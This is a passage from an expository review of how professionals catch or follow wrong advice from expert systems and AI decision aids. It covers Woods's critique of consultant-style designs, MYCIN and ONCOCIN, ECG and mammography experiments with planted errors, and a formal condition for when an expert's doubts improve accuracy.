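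A technician working under an expert system's direction can either supply whatever the program asks for and wait for the answer, or form a hypothesis about the fault and keep comparing it with the program's questions. If the symptoms point to a motor, for example, a technician using the second approach would find a long run of questions about the power supply odd. Only this approach gives the technician something to check the program against, but it requires doing the whole diagnosis as well as answering the program's questions.

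David Woods co-wrote both the study and the later summary, so the summary is not independent confirmation. The summary also gives no failure rate, so it supports a claim about how such sessions break down, but not about how often.

### Noticing a diagnosis on the wrong track

*Behind Human Error* also gives an example from nuclear power that shows how much a person may have to do to notice a wrong diagnosis. In one type of reactor, water from the reactor runs through tubes in a steam generator and heats separate water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive reactor water leaks into the water outside the tubes. Radiation monitors on that side detect the leak, and the crew knows almost at once what has happened.

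Now suppose that a power failure just before the break has disabled the radiation monitors. The crew sees a low water level and low pressure in the reactor system. These readings fit several faults, and the strongest candidate is a different kind of leak. The only remaining sign of the broken tube is an abnormally high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to appear and which a busy crew may miss or misread. Woods and colleagues report this pattern in real accidents and in simulator runs with experienced crews. Crews diagnosed the textbook version early but took much longer when the radiation signal was missing.

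No expert system advised these crews. If one had, with a rule that diagnosed a broken tube only when the monitors detected radiation, it would have diagnosed the other leak, even though every reading the operator entered was accurate. To catch the mistake, the operator would have had to realise that the monitors showed nothing because they had no power, conclude that a broken tube was still possible, and look for a sign that the system's questions did not cover. An operator who only answered those questions would have had no reason to do this.

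Paper instructions cause similar problems. Studies of nuclear operators following written procedures in real and simulated emergencies found two kinds. Some operators kept following the procedure when circumstances called for a change. Others saw that the procedure did not fit, but their own adaptation failed, for example because they overlooked a side effect. Noticing that the guidance is wrong is therefore not enough, because a technician who rightly rejects a diagnosis still has to find the fault.

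Smith and Goodman (1984), whose work Woods and colleagues cite, tested people on a simpler task, assembling an electrical circuit from instructions. People made fewer errors when added text related the steps to the circuit's structure and function than when the instructions were just a sequence of steps. The experiment tested how well people followed sound instructions, not whether they could spot bad ones, but it suggests that explaining the device might help technicians too. A rule trace covers only the program's own steps, and a technician may need to know how the device works to judge whether those steps make sense.

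### The person as data gatherer and filter

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, had already argued that the usual design of expert systems would cause such problems. Woods, who then worked at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, described an imaginary "computer consultant". The user starts a session, and the machine controls data gathering and offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution.

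In this design, the person gathers data, because the program cannot see the patient or the broken machine, and filters out bad solutions, because the program is usually but not always right. Woods complains that designers don't choose this arrangement deliberately. They set out to build a program that solves problems, and leave the user whatever tasks they do not automate. The design problem then becomes how to use the person to connect the program to the world, rather than how to connect the program to the person.

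Woods left readers to judge how closely real systems matched this description. MYCIN matched it quite well in the order of events and in who controlled the questions. Its WHY, HOW and CHANGE commands gave the doctor more than a yes-or-no choice, but none let the doctor add a new hypothesis or an unlisted fact to the reasoning.

To win users' acceptance, Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested in a 1983 report, quoted by Woods, that physicians be allowed to report the facts they considered important, "even if they are not used internally". A doctor who typed in such a fact would feel consulted and might reasonably believe that the program had taken it into account. Someone who wanted to dispute the advice would be worse off than with a program that openly had no room for the fact.

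Filtering is also difficult because the program may not offer one clear solution to accept or reject. It might list a worn sensor at .6 and a cracked pump housing at .3. The sensor has the higher score, but a cracked housing might destroy the pump within the hour. Woods asks whether the machine's solution is then the most likely fault or the one that matters most given its consequences. The scores do not settle this. They are often good enough only to rank the candidates, but a technician could easily read .6 and .3 as meaning that the sensor is twice as likely to be at fault.

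If the program gets stuck, the user may have to begin again. Woods quotes a description of software that lays out the wiring of integrated circuits. The program leaves five wires unconnected, and an experienced designer is supposed to finish the work. The designer does not know why the program placed the parts as it did, or why it could not connect the remaining wires, and so has to rethink the whole layout. A technician who takes over from an expert system after twenty questions is in much the same position, unless the system can show which faults it has ruled out and why.

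### Responsibility without authority

A person who can only accept or reject the advice is still responsible for the result. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. The user has the authority to overrule the machine in principle, but may not have it in practice if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods expected some people to respond by always rejecting the machine's advice, perhaps after finding grounds to call it unreliable, and others to leave every decision to the machine, whatever the circumstances.

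When people refer a problem to a human specialist, they usually hand over both the decision and the responsibility for it. The imaginary consultant takes over most of the decision and leaves the responsibility behind. Calling its output "advice" changes little, according to Woods and colleagues, because critics who know how the case ended can blame the user whatever the user did:

| What the user did | What turned out later | The likely criticism |
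|---|---|---|
| Rejected the advice | The advice was right | Ignored a correct diagnosis |
| Followed the advice | The advice was wrong | Failed to notice an error |
| Rejected the advice | The advice was wrong, but so was the user's own solution | Failed to solve the problem |

The paper describes the research on splitting responsibility from authority as limited but consistent. Its fullest example doesn't involve a computer. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the managers of another plant ordered staff to follow every written procedure word for word. Hirschhorn (1993) found that the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers could be wrong either for breaking a procedure or for following a bad one, and asking for a change took a long time. They developed a covert way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted,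 not what he said".

The plant's managers, not its paper, created most of that bind, and managers probably do the same with expert systems. Two workshops might use the same diagnostic program but treat mistakes differently. In the first, technicians must justify every override in writing, and nobody asks about faults they missed by following the program. In the second, managers review both mistaken overrides and faults missed by following the program. Technicians in the first workshop have a good reason to stop objecting, even if they can reject the program's advice with a single key. Woods's argument is therefore a sound warning about where the design can lead, but the design alone does not determine whether people dare to overrule the program.

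Anaesthetists face a version of the problem with a much simpler machine. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood through the skin, and its readings can be unreliable when little blood reaches the tissue. If it shows 80%, either the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is wrong. Woods and colleagues ask how much evidence against a machine is enough to justify disregarding it. Setting that amount requires deciding whether it would be worse to trust a false reading or disregard a correct one.

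### The skill needed to object

Technicians can reject a bad diagnosis only if they recognise it, which takes practice at diagnosis. Woods feared that users who left diagnosis to the machine would gradually lose this skill, and that newcomers would never acquire it. The loss would be hard to notice while the program was right, and would matter most in the rare cases where it was wrong. Woods based this concern on experience with automated control systems, whose operators must take over when the automation fails, but posed it as an open question for expert systems. Woods also wrote that very little was known about what helps people to filter another decision maker's solutions.

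Good explanations might help preserve technicians' diagnostic skill, but some companies had reasons not to provide them. Woods had heard developers of commercial systems worry that a series of rule traces would help competitors build a similar product. Some also played down explanations that would make users better at diagnosis, because a skilled employee could leave and compete with the company. These reports come from conversations, not a survey, but they suggest that when a technician cannot inspect the system's reasoning, the cause may be a business decision rather than a technical limit.

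Users can protect themselves by working out their own diagnosis before comparing it with the expert system's. Woods thought this plausible but wasteful, since two problem solvers do the same job separately. Engineers distinguish between adding a second part of the same kind and adding one that works differently, and Woods wanted designers to ask which would make the pair of problem solvers more reliable. A technician trained by the specialist who supplied the system's rules may add little, while one who knows the history of the equipment being repaired has knowledge the system lacks. Woods considered systems that comment on the user's own plan a more promising way to combine person and program.

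### Testing the pair

Woods's main proposal was that builders should treat the person and the program as one system and test how well they perform together, which should be better than either could achieve alone. Builders had defined the system as the program and tested whether its answers were usually right. Woods cites the blind test of MYCIN's prescriptions by Yu and colleagues as an example.

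Some invented numbers show why this matters. A program finds the right fault in 80 cases out of 100, and a technician working alone finds it in 70. The technician can solve 12 of the 20 cases that the program gets wrong, so together they could reach 92. In practice, the technician corrects the program in only 4 of these cases and wrongly overrules it in 10 others:

80 + 4 − 10 = 74

The technician and the program together do worse than the program alone, and testing the program by itself would never show this. How close a pair comes to 92 depends on how well the technician can tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones.

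A better partnership between technician and expert system would need a different kind of conversation. Woods drew on studies by Alty and Coombs (1980) of people who advised users of university computers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took charge, asked for specific information and offered a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better meetings, someone with partial knowledge consulted a specialist, and the two shared control while they worked out what the problem was.

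Woods saw a striking parallel between the unsatisfactory meetings and the imaginary consultant. On this view, a good adviser can also answer questions such as what would happen if the user replaced a part, what side effects the replacement would have, and what must be true before it could work. However, the evidence comes from conversations between people, and a program that shared control could still give bad advice.

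Researchers have taken up the proposal, though slowly. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review, describes new methods for testing people and machines at a joint task, including Joint Activity Testing. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) draws on 120 articles to produce design guidelines. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and thirteen others tried a revised version. Their feedback shows whether designers find the guidelines usable, but not whether people using the resulting systems catch more errors.

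### What the builders could answer

The builders of expert systems could reasonably argue that advice that is usually right is worth having when the alternative is worse, and MYCIN's blind test and the audit of hospital prescriptions suggested that it often was. If a program is right more often than the person it advises, that person would do better on average by following it without question. An explanation gives the person a chance to catch some of the remaining errors, and even imperfect checking improves the result if it rejects more bad answers than good ones.

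Woods suspected that users often rejected expert systems because of poor design, especially when the design put the machine in control. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the MYCIN project's own account, gives more ordinary reasons why the program was never introduced on the wards. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. Two of the project's infection specialists were also leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to get, and the team wanted to move on to new research.

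These obstacles are real, and they are enough to explain why a busy doctor would avoid an hour at a terminal, without any theory of joint systems. But the team only predicted the rejection that the chapter describes, because it never put MYCIN into routine use. The chapter also supports part of Woods's point, because it reports that users had to wait for MYCIN to ask about a fact, even one they knew to be crucial. The team had chosen backward chaining largely because it allowed short answers, so the program didn't have to understand a free description of the patient. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built an addition called BAOBAB that let doctors volunteer facts at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

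The project's next system, ONCOCIN, dealt with both complaints. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and the Stanford cancer clinic had used it on a limited scale since May 1981. Its screen imitated the paper form that doctors already filled in, so it replaced a task instead of adding one. A session took 5 to 7 minutes. Doctors could enter facts in any order and had to enter only two blood counts and any recent radiation treatment. They could then accept or modify the recommended treatment.

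ONCOCIN saved time and returned control to the doctor in one step, so its use in the clinic doesn't show which of the two mattered more. Regular use also doesn't mean that doctors catch mistakes. A quick and pleasant program might even make it easier for them to accept a bad recommendation.

### Faults diagnosed over the telephone

*Expert systems in (inter)action* (Whalen and Vinkhuyzen, 2000) studies a second workplace case, in which staff used an expert system to diagnose faults in copiers, printers and other document machines over the telephone. Like Woods, Whalen and Vinkhuyzen object to designs that put nearly all the knowledge in the program and leave the user to enter data and retrieve answers.

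Whalen and Vinkhuyzen disagree with Woods about the remedy. Woods wanted designers to combine the partial knowledge of a person and a machine. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen think that dividing tasks between the two is a secondary problem. They think developers too readily assume that machines can do what people do, and should start from the fundamental differences between human action and the operation of a machine.

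A caller might tell telephone support staff that the copies look dirty. The program requires a choice between spots, lines and a grey background, but the person taking the call cannot see the page. A good listener might notice the caller hesitate and ask for a description, but the program receives only the selected category. If "lines" is wrong, the diagnosis may be useless even if all the later questions are sensible. A technician at the machine could look at the page again, whereas telephone staff have to question the caller's words as well as the program's advice.

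Vinkhuyzen and Whalen (2007), in *Expert system technology in work practice*, studied technicians who repaired such machines for Xerox. They observed and filmed the technicians using Pride, an expert system that followed a series of earlier diagnostic aids, and traced how Xerox had developed it. They found problems with the designers' assumptions about how technicians work and what information they need. The designers of the migraine program had made a similar mistake about patients.

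Close observation of this kind can show that a problem exists and how it arises. A single session in which a technician follows every instruction and ends up with the wrong part shows that correct data entry does not guarantee a sound diagnosis. Such observation cannot establish a failure rate, because researchers rarely pick sites and faults at random. Testing whether technicians who steer the program catch more errors than those who only answer its questions would require giving both groups the same faults, including some that the program gets wrong, and counting how many each group repairs. Otherwise, any difference may arise because better technicians choose to steer.

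## Experiments in which professionals were given wrong advice

To test whether professionals catch bad advice, researchers have planted errors in it and recorded the professionals' answers. These experiments show who made a mistake more clearly than why. A doctor who adopts a program's wrong answer may have noticed nothing odd, or may have had doubts but deferred to the program. Some doctors would have made the same mistake without the program. A reminder to look harder might help a doctor who noticed nothing, but it would do little for one who had doubts and deferred. Most of the experiments record only the final answer, so any evidence of how a doctor reached it has to come from the way the experiment was designed.

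### Advice that people hardly read

Will's *True and False Dependence on Technology* (1991) reports an early experiment of this kind with engineers who interpret oil-well tests. In a common form of the test, an engineer shuts the well, records how the pressure builds up, and infers from the curve how easily fluid moves through the rock. Different kinds of rock can produce similar curves, so the interpretation takes judgement. Expert systems for this work already existed, including the one in Mensch's *WES, a Well Test Analysis Expert System* (1988). Will gave expert and novice engineers a faulty system, and it misled both groups. The engineers' wrong answers alone don't show whether those who could have interpreted the curve themselves failed to do so, or did so but didn't trust their own interpretation enough to prefer it.

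Dijkstra ran two experiments on how people take in a program's advice. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) describes the earlier one, in which 84 people answered questions about advice that rested on the same arguments but was attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. The participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was labelled as an expert system's and written as if-then rules.

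MYCIN's designers displayed its rules so that doctors could dispute them. If displaying rules makes a problem look easy, it may also discourage people from checking. But this experiment measured what people believed about the advice, and those beliefs don't necessarily lead to mistakes.

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) drew on a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the arguments, which takes effort, or rely on a cue such as the source's reputation. Of 71 people who received incorrect advice from an expert system, 36 agreed with it every time. They reported less mental effort than the 35 who disagreed at least once, found the cases easier, and scored lower on recall questions. Dijkstra concludes that they hardly studied the advice and trusted the system instead.

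The recall scores suggest that these people failed to notice the errors, because someone who had found a flaw in an argument but agreed anyway would probably have remembered the argument. However, the participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in, so less attentive participants may have agreed more and remembered less regardless of the source of the advice.

People may also leave an error uncorrected because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

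Doctors may not share the faith in computers that Dijkstra's participants expressed, or may not act on it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which clinicians with a low opinion of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. Attributing advice to a computer therefore does not always make it more persuasive, and bad advice from a respected colleague may be as harmful.

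### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The machine that records it often prints a suggested interpretation, so doctors who are not heart specialists have long worked with a program's advice. For *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without the printed interpretation. Some of the interpretations were right and others were wrong, judged against cardiologists' findings.

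| | Without the computer's interpretation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings read correctly where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Findings read correctly where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong interpretation | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Correct advice raised the residents' accuracy by 15 points. Wrong advice lowered it by about 8 points, but that drop could be due to chance (p = .13). *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes their accuracy as dropping far below its level without advice, which is a stronger claim than these figures justify. Wrong advice had a much clearer effect on agreement, as residents gave the computer's wrong answer almost twice as often when they could see it.

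The residents also gave that wrong answer about a third of the time when they hadn't seen it, so roughly half of the 67.7% is mistakes they would probably have made anyway. Without the unaided readings, it would have been easy to attribute the whole figure to automation bias.

A printed ECG interpretation gives conclusions without reasons, so the residents could check it only by reading the trace themselves. On their own they were right about half the time, and a doctor at that level will often be unable to recognise a wrong interpretation, even after looking carefully.

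Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, came closer to distinguishing failure to notice an error from deference to the computer. At teaching conferences, 105 residents heard a short case, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. Some were given an ECG with a wrong computer interpretation, and the others were given one with no interpretation. According to *Article review* (2010), a summary on a medical blog, the two groups classified the ECG similarly. Yet 30% of those given the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among the 48 residents who thought the ECG showed blocked or reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, the figures were 54% and 25%.

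The researchers would have found no harm if they had recorded only how the residents classified the ECG. The residents seem to have read the trace themselves and then let the printed text influence how urgently they acted, which looks more like deference than a failure to look. This might even be a reasonable way to use a second opinion, since two sound readings that agree justify bolder treatment. The residents' mistake would then be trusting the printed reading too much.

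*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* provides figures from ordinary primary care in a Swedish region. The ECG software diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disturbances in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. Physicians left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate drugs against blood clots as a result. The physicians evidently corrected the other 53, a better record than the laboratory figures might suggest. But the researchers had to rely on patient records, and they looked only at patients in whom the software had reported a disturbance, so they could not count the disturbances it missed.

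### Planted errors in mammography

Radiologists who read mammograms have more relevant training for their task than residents have for ECGs, so they should be better able to recognise an error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment, reports the size of each group in its press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

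| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but little when it was right. Even so, the very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, misjudged over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

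The table compares radiologists' scores after wrong suggestions with their scores after right ones, not with their unaided scores, so it doesn't show how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have judged 65% of the mammograms correctly without help. The 37-point drop in the table would then combine a gain of about 17 points from right suggestions with a loss of about 20 from wrong ones.

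It is also unclear how many radiologists noticed a problem. One who hesitated between two neighbouring categories and then chose the suggested one would have received the same score as one who never considered the right category.

The radiologists had little reason to be suspicious at first, because the run of ten right suggestions made the system seem credible. They could see a heatmap but no real reasoning, since the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. But 12 in 40 suggestions were wrong, so an alert reader had plenty of chances to become suspicious later. Sánchez points out that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced radiologists can be misled, but a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

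*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm.

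For cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. The wrong advice was a missing mark, so the readers had to notice something the system had left out, as with the skin sores that MYCIN's questions didn't cover.

Eye-tracking suggests that they searched these cases a little less with the tool. Their gaze settled 0.44 times per second with it and 0.47 times without it. This fits a failure to notice better than it fits deference. But the change is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections, and a rate for the whole case does not show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

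When the tool raised a false alarm, the readers still did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on their own but only two did so with the tool. The tool had marked three areas, but their low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 may have reassured the readers.

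The readers may instead have become less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round, which would explain both the additional missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. The order of the rounds could have contributed to this change, because everyone read the cases unaided first.

An AI tool can also improve how radiologists search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient as long as the tool marks the right places, but it could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer elsewhere.

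### How far experience protects

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in which health professionals used AI advice on tasks within their own field. They included only studies with at least 30 participants, which excludes both experiments on wrong advice in mammography, so their review is a largely separate test of the role of experience. Two of the studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Ten measured how closely people followed the advice in general. Experts followed it less in five of these, and the other five found no clear relationship.

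The results on performance were also mixed. AI advice helped experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. The studies defined "expert" differently, from a subspecialist to someone with a few more years of practice, which may explain some of the variation in results.

Other recent experiments mostly show that experience gives some protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), incorrect AI feedback reduced the accuracy of student radiographers by 9.6% and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3%. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites earlier work by Tschandl and colleagues in which incorrect advice misled even experienced clinicians.

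Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. One way to measure its influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or .5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the pathologist adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the pathologist and the AI start with the same number. The researchers analyzed their data with a related statistical model, in which the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate.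 More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after inaccurate advice. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure.

This experiment recorded each pathologist's estimate without the AI, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did not do. It still cannot show that anyone knowingly gave up a correct answer, because the pathologists may not have remembered their first estimates after two weeks, and some estimates would have changed even without advice.

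The task also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had domain experts do tasks from their own work. Several of the others used paid online workers on subjects they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People who want to finish quickly may accept advice that a professional would check, which is a good reason not to apply figures from online workers directly to doctors. But in the mammography experiments, professionals did a familiar task and the effects were still large.

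The evidence up to 2026 suggests that experienced professionals tend to follow wrong advice less often than beginners do, but still often enough to cause harm.

Professionals also cannot rely on their own confidence to detect wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. Their confidence did not reflect whether the system was right. They felt somewhat more confident with the system than without it, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .058). *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) studied cardiologists and other doctors in advanced training and found that their confidence correlated poorly with how well they interpreted ECGs.

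Long experience may protect people less against wrong advice if they stop practising without the system. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so the study does not establish a lasting loss of skill. But it is early evidence for Woods's fear that people who leave diagnosis to a machine gradually get worse at it.

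### Right advice that professionals reject

Experts may resist wrong advice because they recognise it as wrong or because they are reluctant to accept any advice. Jackson and colleagues think reluctance explains much of the pattern. Experts generally trusted AI less, which protected them from wrong advice but also kept them from benefiting from correct advice. The review adds that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

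*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their initial diagnosis. Experienced radiologists who dismissed the advice were also more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

Something similar may happen on hospital wards. Jackson and colleagues mention two trials, one of them on preventing blood clots in children, in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. The unchanged outcomes alone do not prove that the clinicians were wrong to reject the recommendations, which may have been no better than their own plans.

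However, experience does not necessarily make people stubborn. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a 2025 experiment in which primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections. The researchers calculated one ratio for how much the supposed AI misled participants and another for how much participants stuck to wrong diagnoses despite its advice. In either column, a value above 1 is undesirable.

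| Clinical experience | Misled by wrong advice | Clung to own wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Both columns fell with experience. The most experienced physicians were the hardest to mislead and the readiest to accept a correction, which suggests that they judged the advice on its merits. If they had merely been more reluctant to accept advice, the second column should have risen. This is only one experiment with one kind of diagnosis, but it is a counterexample to the idea that experts reject good advice out of pride or habit.

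*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were not yet experienced professionals, but their results show that studying only one of these two errors would be misleading.

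If an experiment counts only how often people follow wrong advice, a participant who rejected everything the system offered would get a perfect score, even if the system was usually right. A warning that made everyone more suspicious would also look like a success, because the results would not show the correct advice they now rejected. The 35 participants in Dijkstra's experiment who disagreed with the incorrect advice at least once may have been careful readers, but some of them may have been just as ready to disagree with correct advice.

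Because Tsai and colleagues measured the effects of both right and wrong advice, their figures allow a rough estimate of when the advice was worth having. Right advice raised accuracy by 15.0 points and wrong advice lowered it by 8.4. If r is the share of findings on which the advice is right, the gains and losses balance when

15.0 × r = 8.4 × (1 − r), so r = .36

On these figures, despite the loss of 8.4 points, the residents would benefit from seeing the computer's interpretation if it was right for more than about 36% of the findings. This estimate assumes that the residents would react the same way however often the computer was wrong, and it counts every mistake equally. The threshold could be different for a condition that is rarely fatal if missed but has a dangerous treatment, or for one that is often fatal if missed but has a safe treatment.

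Large screening trials show that a radiologist who responded to the eye-tracking experiment by ignoring every AI mark would probably miss some cancers that the AI would have helped to find. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial does not show how often the radiologists followed a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one, so it cannot rule out the mistakes seen in the eye-tracking experiment.

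## How well an expert must tell good advice from bad

In the ECG experiment by Tsai and colleagues, seeing the computer's interpretation was better than reading the trace alone if the computer was right for more than about 36% of findings. On the same figures, if the computer was right more than about 60% of the time, the residents would have done better to copy every interpretation without looking at the trace than to weigh the advice. An expert's doubts improve the result only if the expert can discriminate (accept right advice more often than wrong advice) well enough to do better than someone who accepts everything.

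Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out how well is well enough. In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. Suppose the person accepts half of the advice at random, and is right in 40% of the cases where they reject it:

.5 × .7 + .5 × .4 = .55

The person now does worse with the aid than without it, although the aid is the better of the two.

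A more perceptive person might accept 70% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice. In 100 cases, that gives:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | 49 | 9 |
| Person rejects it | 21 | 21 |

The person gets 49 cases right by accepting good advice, and about 17 more by using their own answers in the 42 cases where they reject the advice. The total of 66 is higher than the 60 they would get working alone, but lower than the 70 they would get by accepting all the advice. Accepting everything scores higher because half of the rejected recommendations are right, compared with 40% of the person's own answers in those cases.

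40% is quite plausible for someone who normally achieves 60%. If a case has only one right answer, anyone who rejects it and chooses another will be wrong.

### The general condition

Let p be the share of advice that is right and u the person's accuracy after rejecting advice. The person accepts a share h of the right advice and a share f of the wrong advice, and so scores

ph + u[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

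The first term covers the right advice that the person accepts, and the second covers everything the person rejects. Someone who always accepts scores p. Weighing the advice does better if the person corrects more answers than they spoil:

u(1 − p)(1 − f) > (1 − u)p(1 − h)

Rearranged, this becomes

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − h) > [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − u) ÷ u]

The left side is the rate at which the person rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. In the example it is .7 ÷ .3, or 2.3. The right side is (.7 ÷ .3) × (.6 ÷ .4), or 3.5, so the left side is too small. For the left side to be larger, someone who rejects 70% of the wrong advice would have to reject less than 20% of the right advice.

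The threshold rises steeply as the system improves. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the threshold is about 12.7, even for a person who is right in 60% of cases after rejecting the advice. In 1,000 cases, such a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A person who rejects 10 of the right answers, about 1%, will replace 4 of them with wrong ones. To make up for that, they must reject nearly 7 of the wrong answers, or 13%. A person who rejected 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, as in the first example, would score 86%, while the system alone would score 95%.

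The condition applies to each kind of case separately, which leaves more room for expert judgement than the threshold of 12.7 suggests. Suppose the same system is right for only 60% of patients with recent burns. The threshold for those patients is 1, so a doctor only has to tell good advice from bad better than chance. A doctor who knows where the system is weak can accept its routine advice and concentrate on the patients with recent burns.

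Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (cited in Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*). *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that a pair is more likely to beat both its members if the person is better than the AI. This follows from the formula, because p is then low compared with u.

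*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an exception. People checked legal requirements for default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, they generally did better than unaided people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

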